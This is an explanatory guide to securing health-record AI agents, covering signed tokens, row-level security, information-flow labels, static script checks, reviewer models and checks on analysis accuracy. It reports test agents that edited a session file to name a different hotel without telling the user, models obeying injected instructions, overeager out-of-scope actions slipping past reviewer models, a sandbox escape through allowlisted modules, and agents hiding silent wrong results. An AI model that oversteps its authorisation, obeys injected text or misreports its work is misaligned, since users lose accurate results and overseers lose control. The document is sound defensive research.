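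The 12 cases in the second row happened because the test setup stored the session's hotel in an ordinary file and let the agents run system commands. The agents in those cases edited the file or made a new one that named a different hotel, and none told the user. The production system instead uses a signed token, which an agent can't forge without the login service's private key. In a separate test, the production server refused all seven kinds of missing, altered or forged credentials that the researchers tried.

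The prompt in the third row appears to work best, but it was tested in only 33 trials, so its failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. Those trials covered only Claude and GPT-5.6, which never followed injected instructions even in tests without such a prompt. In those tests, an older GPT model followed them in 18 of 36 trials and Gemini in 27 of 36. A builder who relies on the model to refuse may lose that protection by switching models.

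For a health agent, the patient's identity should come from the login, and the database should enforce it. This works as follows:

1. The login service issues a signed token that names the patient. For a clinician, the record system issues one when the clinician opens a patient's chart, as Epic does at Saint-Luc.
2. The orchestrator passes the token to the data service. The model and the script never receive it.
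3. The data service verifies the signature and tells the database which patient the session is for.
4. The database adds a condition to every query so that it returns only that patient's rows. PostgreSQL and SQL Server have a built-in feature for this, called *row-level security*.

The tools that the model calls have no field for a patient number, so the model can't use them to request another patient's data. If the database can't restrict queries to the current patient's records, a single module in the application can add that condition to every query. Baig and colleagues use this approach in production but consider it weaker, because code that bypasses the module can read every customer's data, whereas trying to bypass a database rule produces an error.

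The condition has to cover every table in a query. In the hotel system, a booking at one hotel could point to a guest record that another hotel had created, and 15.72% of rows in one pair of tables had such a link. A query that filtered only the bookings would have revealed those guests' names and phone numbers. Health records have similar links, such as between a newborn's record and the mother's.

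Reused database connections are another risk. Many services keep connections open and reuse them for later requests, so a connection that still carries the last patient's identity will return that patient's rows to the next user. Baig and colleagues open a new connection for each request, which took about 0.64 seconds on their network. They now suggest reconsidering reuse, with the identity reset each time. A health service that reuses connections should test the reset as carefully as the login.

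### Labels that follow the data

These rules control what an agent can read, but the agent could still send a laboratory result it is entitled to read to the wrong person. *Information-flow control* addresses this by labelling each piece of data. Anything the agent derives from the data inherits its label, and a program outside the model blocks any action that would send labelled data to a recipient the label excludes.

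Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system of this kind at Microsoft, called FIDES. Its confidentiality labels can list the people who may read an item. When the agent combines two items, only people on both lists may read the result. Suppose a patient shares a blood test with her GP and cardiologist, and an exercise diary with her GP and fitness coach. For a summary of both, the permitted readers are

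{patient, GP, cardiologist} ∩ {patient, GP, coach} = {patient, GP}

If the agent tries to email the summary to the coach, FIDES blocks the email.

An integrity label marks each item as trusted or untrusted, and anything that draws on an untrusted item becomes untrusted too. The system can then block actions with real consequences, such as changing an appointment, unless the decision is based only on trusted data. However, once the agent reads one outside letter, all its later decisions count as untrusted.

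FIDES reduces this problem by giving the main model only a placeholder for the letter. A separate model with no tools reads the letter and can be limited to a narrow answer, such as yes or no to whether the letter requests a follow-up. A one-word answer leaves almost no room to pass an injected instruction to the main model, although the letter can still cause a wrong answer.

In CaMeL, another system, a model writes the whole plan as code from the user's request before seeing any data. Text in the records therefore can't change the plan, but the model also can't adapt the plan to what it finds. That would be a serious limit for a question such as "Is anything unusual in my blood tests, and what might explain it?"

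*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, which lets the model revise its plan and carries the labels over from one plan to the next. GAAP prompts the user the first time an item would go to a new recipient, can save the answer, and logs each disclosure. If a pharmacy's website returns a date of birth that the agent sent it earlier, GAAP labels the date as private again.

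The table shows these systems' results. AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and AgentDyn has tasks that require the agent to adapt more as it works.

| System | Security | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, with GPT-4o | No successful injections on AgentDojo, compared with 152 for an unprotected agent | Office 59% (unprotected 75%), travel 41% (70%), banking 52.5% (98.8%), messaging 47.6% (93.3%) |
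| CaMeL, with GPT-5 | Not measured by Stanley and colleagues | Fewer than GAAP on AgentDojo; 0% on AgentDyn, according to that benchmark's developers |
| GAAP, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Blocked all seven types of attack on its own set of 20 tasks | About the same as an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, 10% worse on AgentDyn |

Stanley and colleagues did not run their attacks on CaMeL because CaMeL needs permissions fixed in advance and does not protect data in its prompt, where their test would have put the private data. FIDES lost tasks partly because of an old model. With o1, a stronger model, it completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other losses are deliberate, since many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. The same rule would stop a health agent from booking whatever appointment a letter requests.

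GAAP completes nearly as many tasks as an unprotected agent, but it is slower and more expensive. Across the two benchmarks, it cost 2.9 times as much and took 188 seconds per task instead of 28. On a larger set of 100 tasks, it prompted the user an average of 1.5 times per task, even with saved answers. It also protects only confidentiality, so a hidden instruction can still change what the agent tells a patient about a result.

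Labels are harder to apply inside a generated script. Stanley and colleagues designed a small planning language for GAAP because existing tools for tracking labels through Python are incomplete. A health agent that uses pandas can instead give every output the combined labels of all the files the script could read. This is another reason to keep the extract narrow, because including an HIV test would put the HIV label on every output, even an average step count.

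Labels also accumulate over a long session until they block harmless actions, a problem called *label creep*. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this problem in teams of agents, without running a language model. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped, but no arrangement removed the problem. They conclude that such systems need a controlled way to relax labels. A health service could, for example, relax the labels on a summary after a separate check has approved it for release.

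FIDES doesn't stop data from leaking through the agent's choice of actions. If an agent looks up dialysis clinics only when a kidney result is abnormal, the search company can guess that the result was abnormal, even if the query contains nothing from the record.

For many health apps, a simple rule about recipients may be enough. On AgentDojo, Ali and colleagues tested a gateway that allowed messages and payments only to recipients who appeared in the user's request or the organisation's directory, and allowed risky actions, such as deletions, only if the user had asked for them. It blocked 88.9% of the attackers' goals that involved an outside effect and left 91 of 97 user tasks unaffected. The test replayed prepared calls, so it doesn't show how a live model would respond to a refusal. Full label tracking is more useful when an agent sends different records to many people.

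### Limits written in a prompt

Prompts often describe limits that they can't enforce. The Personal Health Agent's prompt, for example, lists libraries that aren't available. This helps the model avoid writing scripts that would crash, but it can't stop a script from importing an installed library. Heydari and colleagues also ran the code in a sandbox, so the prompt may not have been the only restriction.

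A builder should be able to name the program that enforces each limit when the model doesn't follow the instruction. The table lists these programs for the question about steps and resting heart rate, assuming the user asks it on 5 December.

| | Allowed | Refused | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | The logged-in user | Everyone else | The signed token and row-level security |
| Tables | The daily summary | Activities, laboratory results, medicines and notes | The data service, which builds the extract from fixed rules |
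| Columns | Date, steps, resting heart rate and hours worn | Sleep, weight and all other columns | The data service |
| Dates | 1 November to 1 December | All other dates | The data service |
| Changes | New files in the temporary folder | Changes to the extract or the original records | The read-only mount and a database account that can only read |
| Tools | Python with the installed libraries | Web search, email and further database queries | The orchestrator, which offers no other tools for this question, and the sandbox's lack of a network |
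| Credentials | None | Passwords, keys and the login token | The data service, which keeps them outside the sandbox |
| Recipients | The user, and the model's host if the contract permits | Everyone else | The orchestrator |

The extract has 31 rows and four columns, or 124 values at most. It includes 1 December so the script can compare the steps on 30 November with the next day's heart rate.

Suppose the script finds that the user's resting heart rate fell by eight beats per minute mid-month, while her steps stayed the same. A new medicine could explain this, since beta blockers slow the heart. The model can request her medicine list, but the orchestrator should get her permission first. If she agrees, the data service can prepare a second extract with the names and start dates of medicines she started in October or November.

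## Checking a script before it runs

The sandbox and the data extract limit the harm a script can do, but they don't show whether the script is worth running. The orchestrator receives every generated script as text, so it can have the script inspected before it runs. In a *static check*, an ordinary program examines the script's text or structure without running it. A second language model or a person can also review the script.

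### How a static check works

Suppose a user asks for her average resting heart rate last month, and the model writes a short pandas script. A checker could handle it as follows:

1. Python's own parser turns the script into an *abstract syntax tree*, a structured outline of the program. The line `x = 1 + 3`, for example, becomes an assignment that contains an addition. Nothing runs at this stage. If the parser fails, the checker rejects the script.
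2. The checker goes through the tree and rejects any kind of statement that isn't on its allowlist. An analysis script rarely needs to define a class, for example.
3. It compares every import and function call with the allowlist. For a large library such as pandas, the list has to name individual functions, because `mean` only calculates, while `to_csv` can write a file.
4. It rejects names that begin and end with two underscores, such as `__class__`. Python uses these names for internal attributes, which can lead from a harmless object to parts of Python that the allowlist leaves out.
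5. It compares the column names in the script with the table's real columns. If the script asks for `resting_hr` and the column is called `resting_heart_rate`, the checker can report the mistake before the script crashes.
6. If the script passes, the orchestrator sends it to the sandbox. If not, the orchestrator returns the reason to the model, which can try again.

Checking a script's syntax tree is more reliable than searching its text, because a comment that mentions a forbidden library doesn't cause a rejection and unusual spacing doesn't hide an import. Some systems use both methods. *SpatialClaw* (2026) describes a spatial reasoning agent whose scripts also go through a text search for functions that write files, such as `to_csv`, in case the tree check misses them.

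Some checkers use a list of forbidden items instead of an allowlist. *MoMHa* (2026) describes one that bans more than a dozen Python modules by name. It adjusts its rules to the risk of the task and uses strict import allowlists for the riskiest tasks, such as writing database queries. A list of forbidden items lets through anything dangerous that its writer overlooked. An allowlist is safer for health records because an oversight blocks something harmless instead.

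Existing security scanners need extra rules to check an agent's scripts. *Agent Audit* (2026) notes that the general-purpose tools Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL don't treat a language model's output as a source of untrusted data.

### DrugClaw's restricted Python

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, give an unusually complete description of such a checker. DrugClaw answers questions about medicines by querying drug databases, such as US drug labels and reports of side effects. It doesn't read patients' records. For each query, a language model writes a short program, because a single fixed form of request would lose filters that only some databases offer. The program has to stay within these limits:

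| Part of the design | Rule |
|---|---|
| Forbidden constructs | `while` loops, `with` blocks, classes, `lambda` functions, global and nonlocal variables, and asynchronous code |
| Permitted modules | `json`, `math`, `re` (for text patterns) and `statistics` |
| Built-in functions | Basic ones such as `len`, `sum`, `sorted` and `print`, but not `open`, `eval`, `exec` or others that reach files or run text as code |
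| Proxy object | The program receives a stand-in for the database tool, which refuses access to internal attributes |
| Time limit | An alarm stops any program that runs too long |
| Fallback | If the program fails, DrugClaw makes a fixed call to the same database |

The proxy stops a program from using the database tool's internal attributes to get into the host process. It protects only that tool, so a builder who copies the design should also block access to internal attributes on every other object.

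The time limit is necessary even without `while` loops, because a `for` loop over a huge range can run for hours. Python acts on this kind of alarm only between its own instructions, so a long calculation inside a compiled library can run past the limit. The orchestrator should also be able to stop the whole process from outside.

DrugClaw logs each use of the fallback but doesn't tell the user. In a health agent, this could mislead the user. If she asks for her average blood pressure since she started a new medicine, the fallback's fixed call might return the average for the whole year. The agent should tell her that it answered a simpler question.

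The checker rejected fewer than 1% of the programs, and fewer than 0.5% of database calls timed out. These figures suggest that the restrictions barely reduce DrugClaw's usefulness, but they don't measure security. The programs came from ordinary test questions rather than attacks, and a checker that accepted every program would also have a low rejection rate.

DrugClaw's four modules are also too few for most agents that analyse wearable data. Adding pandas would bring in hundreds more functions, some of them unsafe.

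### Why a static check can't be the only barrier

A Python script can join pieces of text into a function's name while it runs and then look the function up, so the full name never appears in the script. A checker can refuse the usual lookup functions, such as `getattr`, but permitted libraries may contain other ways to do the same thing.

Hugging Face's widely available agent library, smolagents, has had this kind of weakness. The library includes a restricted version of Python that, according to Hugging Face, works through the syntax tree one operation at a time and enforces rules as it goes. *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, records that attackers could escape the restricted Python in version 1.14.0 by misusing modules and functions on its allowlist. According to GitLab, version 1.17.0 fixed the flaw.

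Hugging Face's *Python code executors* now says this component "is not a security sandbox" and directs users who run untrusted code to an isolated environment. *Autonomous AI Agents*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, warns that adding modules to the smolagents allowlist can create serious vulnerabilities. It recommends that developers write narrow tools for databases and other services instead.

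No checker can be right about every program, although better engineering can close particular gaps. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a script would ever send data. Someone could give it a script that runs a harmless program and sends data only after that program finishes. The checker's answer would reveal whether the program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so such a checker is impossible. A real checker has to reject some harmless scripts, accept some harmful ones, or both.

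For these reasons, the isolation around the script has to hold even when the check fails.

### What a static check is good for

Most bad scripts come from ordinary mistakes, not from attackers, and a static check catches many of these with very little computation. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker built at the bank Capital One. It compares the script's syntax tree with an allowlist, then runs the script step by step with further controls, such as time limits.

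To test STELP, researchers had a language model modify simple programs by inserting faults such as endless loops and attempts to read system files, and people checked the results. STELP blocked all 470 unsafe programs and allowed 98.1% of the 164 safe ones. CodeShield, a Meta scanner that looks for known bad patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

The comparison favours STELP, because Shinde and colleagues built its allowlist around what the safe programs in the test needed. The unsafe programs also weren't written by an attacker who had studied the list. Some problems, such as deadlocks, were caught by the time limit rather than the inspection.

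In a separate speed test, STELP typically added 0.19 milliseconds to a program's running time, and at most 520 milliseconds. When STELP rejected a program, a second language model turned the error into advice for the model that had written the program. This repaired 90.2% of the programs in fewer than two retries, but 8% needed more than ten.

Static checks can also look for some mistakes in the analysis. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes 29 checks on generated control programs. Six concern security, and others look for problems such as a division that might fail or a function that doesn't always return a result.

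Every check also leaves a record. If a clinician questions a figure six months later, the hospital can find the script, see which rules it passed and run it again. Scripts can contain a patient's name or date of birth, so these records need protection too.

### A script with three faults

Suppose a GP asks for the average HbA1c of her diabetes patients this year. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects blood sugar over the past two to three months. The data service prepares an extract with patient numbers, test dates and results, and the model writes this script:

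```python
import pandas as pd
import requests
data = pd.read_csv("extract.csv")
recent = data[data["test_date"] >= "2026-01-01"]
print(recent.head(50))
values = recent["hba1c"]
values = values.fillna(0)
average = values.mean()
count = len(values)
print(round(average, 1), count)
```

The script has three faults. Line 2 imports `requests`, a library for contacting websites. Line 5 prints fifty rows of patient data, although the GP asked only for an average. Line 7 replaces missing results with zero, which makes the average too low.

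The checker rejects line 2 because `requests` isn't on its allowlist. It accepts the other lines because pandas is on the list, the script opens only the permitted file, both column names exist, and `print` and `fillna` are normal parts of data analysis. The model removes the import, which the script never used, and the new version passes with the other two faults still in it.

| Fault | Import check | Sandbox with no network | What would catch it |
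|---|---|---|---|
| Imports a network library | Rejects it | Makes the library useless | The import check |
| Prints fifty patient rows | Accepts it | Lets the rows reach the model | A check on the output |
| Counts missing results as zero | Accepts it | Has no effect on it | A check on the analysis |

So the import check catches only the fault that the sandbox would have made harmless anyway. The printed rows would still go to the company that hosts the model, and the GP would still receive a wrong average with no error message.

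A builder can add rules for the other two faults. The checker could refuse `print` and require a special output function that accepts only single numbers and small summary tables. It could also flag every use of `fillna(0)`, but shouldn't reject them all. A blank in a column of hospital admissions may well mean that there were none, whereas a living patient can't have an HbA1c of zero. The right rule depends on what the column means, which the syntax tree doesn't show.

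### Review by a second model

A second language model can use that kind of background knowledge. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends a separate verifier that examines an agent's plan before anything runs. It advises giving the verifier a different prompt, or using a different model, so that it is less likely to repeat the first model's mistakes. OpenAI found that its code-reviewing model caught more real problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could see the whole project and run code.

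The best-documented reviewers work with programming agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that replaces most requests for the user's permission. A fast filter approves or flags each risky action, and the model reconsiders flagged actions with more careful reasoning.

Anthropic gives the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the reviewer, and removes tool output because it may contain hidden instructions. A health agent's orchestrator can similarly remove comments from a Python script before review. Python's parser discards comments, so the orchestrator can parse the script and rebuild it from the syntax tree.

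In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer caught about 83% of overeager actions, where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The test had only 52 such actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 70% and 91%. The reviewer also caught 94.3% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data and blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

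Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found much higher failure rates. They gave three programming agents tasks such as deleting old files, without fully specifying which files they could delete. The agents' reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reliably help.

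The main problem was missing information, since 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool output. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. The share they wrongly approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they attempted no out-of-scope actions.

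The data service builds the extract from a precise list of permitted patients, columns and dates. The orchestrator can give the reviewer the same list, along with the user's question and the script. Ordinary programs should still enforce those limits. The reviewer is more useful for judgments that fixed rules handle badly, such as whether a script prints more than the user's question requires.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, which checks an action only when the agent asks to act outside the sandbox. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer refused 7 of the other 720. In tests with artificial cases, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions.

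This arrangement suits programming, where the most serious harm usually happens outside the sandbox. But the GP's script runs entirely inside the sandbox, so the arrangement would miss both of its remaining faults. A health agent's reviewer therefore needs to see every script.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security, and their own testers found ways to mislead it. None of these tests used health records, so a builder should test the reviewer on scripts with known faults. If a different company hosts the reviewer, the builder needs a contract with that company too.

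### What people can usefully approve

Users rarely refuse when asked to approve each action, so asking them may not be safer than relying on a second model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate had reached 97% by August 2026, up from the 93% that led Anthropic to add a sandbox to Claude Code.

A high approval rate might only mean that most requests are harmless, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do programming work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic reviewer blocked the same commands 89% of the time. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

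The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was making the case for its automatic reviewer. But Anthropic had hired these testers for coding work, and a patient who can't read Python has even less chance of spotting a fault. *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* (2025), which describes an agent that writes pandas code, similarly notes that non-technical users may not notice silent errors. An app that shows such a user the GP's script and asks for approval mostly shifts the blame for any mistake onto the user.

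A patient can decide whether an answer should use her list of medicines, or whether a summary should go to her fitness coach. A clinician can judge whether a method makes medical sense if the app describes it in ordinary language. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some probably just wanted a different approach, but people also seem to pay more attention to a plan than to a command.

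For the GP's question, the app could show a short description before it runs the script:

- Patients: your diabetes patients tested since 1 January 2026
- Calculation: average HbA1c
- Missing results: counted as zero
- Also shown to the AI model: 50 individual patient rows

A GP would probably object to the last two lines without reading any code. The description has to match the script, so the agent shouldn't write it freely. An ordinary program can fill in most of it from the syntax tree, which contains the column names, the date filter, the call to `fillna(0)` and the instruction to print fifty rows. If the program can't describe part of the script, it should flag that part instead of leaving it out. The app should show these descriptions only for unusual or important analyses, because a GP who sees one for every question may soon stop reading them.

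Reviewing the code itself requires someone who can read it, such as a hospital data analyst. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) describes a procedure in which a static check gives each script a risk score based on its use of files, the network and the operating system. Only scripts that score above a threshold need a person's approval before they run in a container. If no reviewer is available, the system blocks the script, which is also the right default for an app used by patients.

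## Checking that the analysis is right

The sandbox has no effect on whether a script's answer is right, so the builder needs separate checks on the analysis itself.

### Errors that stop the script and errors that don't

If a script refers to a column that doesn't exist, Python raises an error, and the orchestrator receives a message instead of a result. The user may have to wait or may get no answer, but nobody acts on a false figure, as someone might after a silent error, which gives no warning.

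Suppose a user asks, "On average, how many hours have I been sleeping this last month?", one of the sample questions that Heydari and colleagues give. The table has 30 nights. The watch recorded 24 of them, with an average of 444 minutes of sleep. The user didn't wear it on the other six, and the export file shows a zero for each. A script that averages the whole column calculates

(24 × 444 + 6 × 0) / 30 = 355 minutes

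This is 5.9 hours, well below the recommended minimum of seven, while the average for the recorded nights is 7.4 hours. Because of this mistake, a user who sleeps enough would think she is getting over an hour too little each night, and she might ask her doctor for sleeping tablets.

The size and direction of the mistake depend on how the export marks a missing night, because pandas counts zeros in an average but skips blanks. The table assumes, as in the earlier example with blank entries, that nine of the 24 recorded nights were shorter than seven hours.

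| The six unworn nights | Average sleep | Nights under seven hours |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of both calculations (correct) | 7.4 hours | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| Blank, with no special handling | 7.4 hours | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Zero, with no special handling | 5.9 hours | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The same code makes this user's sleep look better than it was with one export format and worse with the other.

### What the tests of Google's agents measured

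Merrill and colleagues counted how many of PHIA's responses included code that raised an error, such as a syntax mistake or a missing column. Of the responses that used code, 19.2% contained such an error, compared with 39.5% when the same model had a single attempt at writing code. PHIA recovered from its error in 11.4% of cases. These figures exclude mistakes that did not raise an error.

Seven data scientists also rated 595 responses without knowing which system each came from. They gave PHIA higher marks for overall code quality and for avoiding invented content. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the code used the right columns, covered the right period or interpreted the question correctly. Such mistakes often produce no error message, so the loop may have helped mainly with crashes. However, two experts who classified the errors in PHIA's open-ended answers found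 that it misread data less often.

Heydari and colleagues tested whether the Personal Health Agent's code gave the right results. Seven data scientists wrote 173 unit tests for 25 questions, each paired with a highly rated analysis plan. A *unit test* runs a piece of code on a small input and compares the result with a known answer. Some of the inputs had too little data or needed complicated preparation. The data science agent passed 75.5% of the tests at the first attempt, and its base model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, passed 58.4%. The agent also had a lower rate of errors in handling the data, which typically make the rest of an analysis unusable (11.0%, compared with 25.4% for the base model).

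Up to five retries raised the agent's pass rate to 79.0%, fixing only about one in seven failures. The agent retries only after a crash, so the 355-minute result would not trigger a retry.

A retry can turn a visible error into a silent one. Suppose the export marks nights when the device wasn't worn with the word "none", and the script crashes when it tries to average the data. The model may fix the crash by replacing "none" with zero. The new script then runs without an error but returns an average of 5.9 hours, which is too low because it counts those nights as zero hours of sleep.

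These tests started from good plans, so the pass rates don't reflect planning mistakes. But Heydari and colleagues describe the 25 pairs as challenging, so the agent may do better on everyday questions.

### What newer models still get wrong

Both agents ran on Gemini models that are now old, so more recent studies give a better idea of current error rates. Heydari and colleagues found that their design also improved results with GPT and Claude models.

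*AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested nine models on data from ten synthetic people. Most of the datasets had a complication that occurs in real exports, such as missing days, a change of time zone, or a phone and a watch that counted the same steps. The models read the full table as text and wrote no code. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 98 of the 100 questions correctly, and GPT-6.2 Astra answered 96 correctly. Gemini 4 Neon answered 82 correctly, but its other 18 runs hit a length limit before giving an answer. Llama 3.3 70B, which an organisation can run on its own servers, answered 63 correctly.

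The best models can therefore handle many of these complications, at least in small tables with clear questions. Hospital records are harder. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six recent agents 75 healthcare tasks, and the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, completed 57.3%. Some tasks involved scans and tissue images, but the difficult ones also included data-quality audits, in which the agent had to find impossible values and contradictions that the researchers had planted in real hospital records. *WearableQA* (2026) tested 14 models on real wearable histories of up to 500 days, and most reasoned better about clinical health than about the underlying data.

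When agents fail, they often give no sign of it. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 failed runs by DS-STAR, a data analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own work with a language model. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a wrong result that looked normal. The tasks were general data analysis, so the share may differ for health records.

*Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) shows how far one such mistake can spread. The researchers had eight models small enough for consumer hardware prepare data from a long-running study of young people in England. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, got 85.9% of 102 variables right. Many of the errors came from missing data. When the researchers left missing values out of the comparison, Gemma's share of correct variables rose from 86.2% to 94.4%.

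A weaker model, Ministral 3 14B, labelled some missing incomes "1" instead of "−1". In a later analysis, this changed the estimated effect of having paid work at age 19 on income at age 32 from −£38.64 to +£10.60. The script ran without warnings, and the researchers found the mistake only by comparing the data cell by cell with a version that people had prepared.

Human analysts make such mistakes too. Nixon and colleagues cite a study that found coding errors in a quarter of the papers it assessed from major economics and political science journals.

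### Writing a plan before the code

A builder can start checking before any code exists by requiring a written plan. For the sleep question, it could look like this:

- Period: the 30 nights from 5 November to 4 December 2026
- Measure: minutes asleep, not time in bed
- Missing nights: leave out blanks and zeros
- Minimum data: 20 recorded nights
- Calculation: average of the recorded nights

The orchestrator can refuse to run a script until every line has an entry. This catches decisions the model would otherwise make by accident, such as whether "this last month" means November or the past 30 days.

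Heydari and colleagues scored plans against a 26-item rubric. The average score was 53.7% for the base model and 75.6% for the data science agent. The largest gain was on checking whether there was enough data. Another language model did the scoring, but its scores agreed closely with those of human experts on a separate set of plans.

A plan can still rest on a wrong assumption about the data. The Personal Health Agent's planner works from a summary of the tables. If nights when the user didn't wear the device are recorded as zeros, a count of blank cells will miss them and the table will look complete. The summary should therefore include each column's lowest value and its number of zeros.

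Plans also get less reliable as the analysis gets more complicated. In *ClinAgent*, Jaime Yan (2026) had a language model write specifications for the variables in a clinical trial. It got 72.1% right overall, but more than 96% in simple areas and less than 55% in complex ones. This was a single trial, but it suggests that a hospital should have an expert review the plans for its most common questions, so that the agent can reuse the approved plans.

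Even a correct plan doesn't guarantee correct code, because the script may not follow it.

### Assertions about the data

An *assertion* is a line of code that states a condition and stops the script if the condition is false. It turns a silent error into a visible one. The sleep script could begin with these:

```python
sleep = data["minutes_asleep"].dropna()
assert data["date"].is_unique
assert data["date"].between("2026-11-05", "2026-12-04").all()
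assert sleep.between(60, 960).all()
```

After the first line removes blanks, the assertions check that no date appears twice, every date falls within the period, and every recorded night has between one and 16 hours of sleep. The six zeros fail the last check, so the script stops before it calculates an average. A person might really sleep for only 40 minutes, so someone should check a value that fails before deleting it.

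Range checks catch some unit errors. An HbA1c of 6.5%, for example, is the same result as 48 mmol/mol. If a column of percentages contains a 48, some of its results are probably in mmol/mol.

Assertions can also check how a script combines tables. In PHIA's activity table, a day with two workouts appears twice. If a script joins this table to the daily one and then averages sleep, it counts that night's sleep twice. An assertion that each date appears only once after the join would catch this.

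Yan and colleagues built a system with checks of this kind. It won't combine two tables that each have several rows unless the agent specifies how the rows match or confirms that the result should include every combination. It also rejects a search for a value that isn't in the column, such as "female" in a column that contains only "F" and "M". It applies the second check only when it has a complete list of the column's values, because relying on a partial preview could block a correct script.

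Across 1,054 tasks, this system made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. The checks account for only part of the difference, because the system also searches the source files differently. Errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of the delivered results, but errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. It is harder for a program to detect that the user meant a different month than to detect that a join has duplicated rows.

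Assertions also miss wrong values that look plausible. In Kodathala and colleagues' synthetic data, one person took 7,409 steps in a day, but adding the phone's count to the watch's gave 11,405. Both totals are normal for a healthy adult. Similarly, a weight of 154 could be in pounds or kilograms.

If the model writes the assertions into its own script, it can get past a failed assertion by deleting it. The orchestrator should therefore run the most important checks itself, on the extract before the script starts and on the result afterwards.

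### Tests on synthetic records

Before release, a builder can test the agent on made-up records with known answers. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, describe a method that works as follows:

1. An expert chooses a clean table and a question, and writes a program that calculates the answer.
2. A second program plants a flaw in the table, such as a missing value, a placeholder like 9999, an impossible heart rate or an end time before the start time.
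3. The second program also produces a repaired table. Running the first program on this table gives the correct answer.
4. The agent receives the flawed table and the question, with no warning about the flaw, and the tester compares its answer with the correct one.

OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, scored 100% on the clean tables when it could run code, but its performance dropped by 59% on the flawed ones. So a builder who tests only with clean tables could miss most of an agent's mistakes.

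For the sleep question, the builder could mark the six unworn nights with blanks, zeros, −1 and 9999 in turn, and check that the agent answers 444 minutes each time. The builder should run each test several times, because a model can write a different script each time it gets the same question, and repeat the tests after changing the model or its prompt.

These tests show how often the agent makes mistakes, but they can't show whether a new script is correct. One way to test a new script is to change its data in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. Adding six more unworn nights, for example, shouldn't change the average sleep on recorded nights. With the faulty script, the average falls from 355 minutes to 296, which exposes the mistake even if nobody knows the right answer. The added nights must have the same marker that the real export uses for unworn nights.

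Another option is for the agent to write less new code, as with the fixed tools described earlier. *CodeClinic* (2026) proposes turning clinical guidelines into verified Python libraries, which a health agent could call for standard calculations.

Synthetic tests miss any flaw that nobody thought to plant, and the answer key can be wrong. Kodathala and colleagues found that PHIA's reference answers for "the last N days" actually cover N + 1 days. Their software matched 94.7% of 1,837 reference answers when it used PHIA's periods, but only 78.1% when it followed the wording of the questions. An agent that counted the days correctly could lose marks on this test, and a builder who tuned an agent to match the key could introduce an error that goes unnoticed.

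### A second, independent program

In clinical trials, a second programmer often writes a separate program from the same specification, and the team compares the results. This is called *dual programming*. The sponsor of the trial behind *ClinAgent* had a policy requiring it.

A health agent can check an analysis by having a second model write its own script. The orchestrator gives that model the plan and a description of the table, but not the first script, then runs both scripts in the sandbox and compares the results. If one script divides by 30 and the other by 24, the results differ. The comparison doesn't show which result is right, so the agent has to find the cause or tell the user that it couldn't confirm the answer.

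In the study by Nixon and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B's data gave the correct figure of −£38.64 for paid work and income, while Ministral 3 14B's gave +£10.60. Anyone who compared the two figures would have known that at least one was wrong, even without the version that people had prepared.

Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence, because both may contain the same mistake. In the step-count example from Kodathala and colleagues, the model gpt-oss-120b answered once from the full table and once using tools that fetched the data. Both times it added the phone's steps to the watch's and got 11,405. Two different models can also make the same mistake, especially if they work from the same plan and the same misleading column name.

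Suppose two programs are each wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases. But if half of each program's mistakes come from the same misreading of the data, both are wrong in at least 10% of cases, and they will often agree on the wrong answer.

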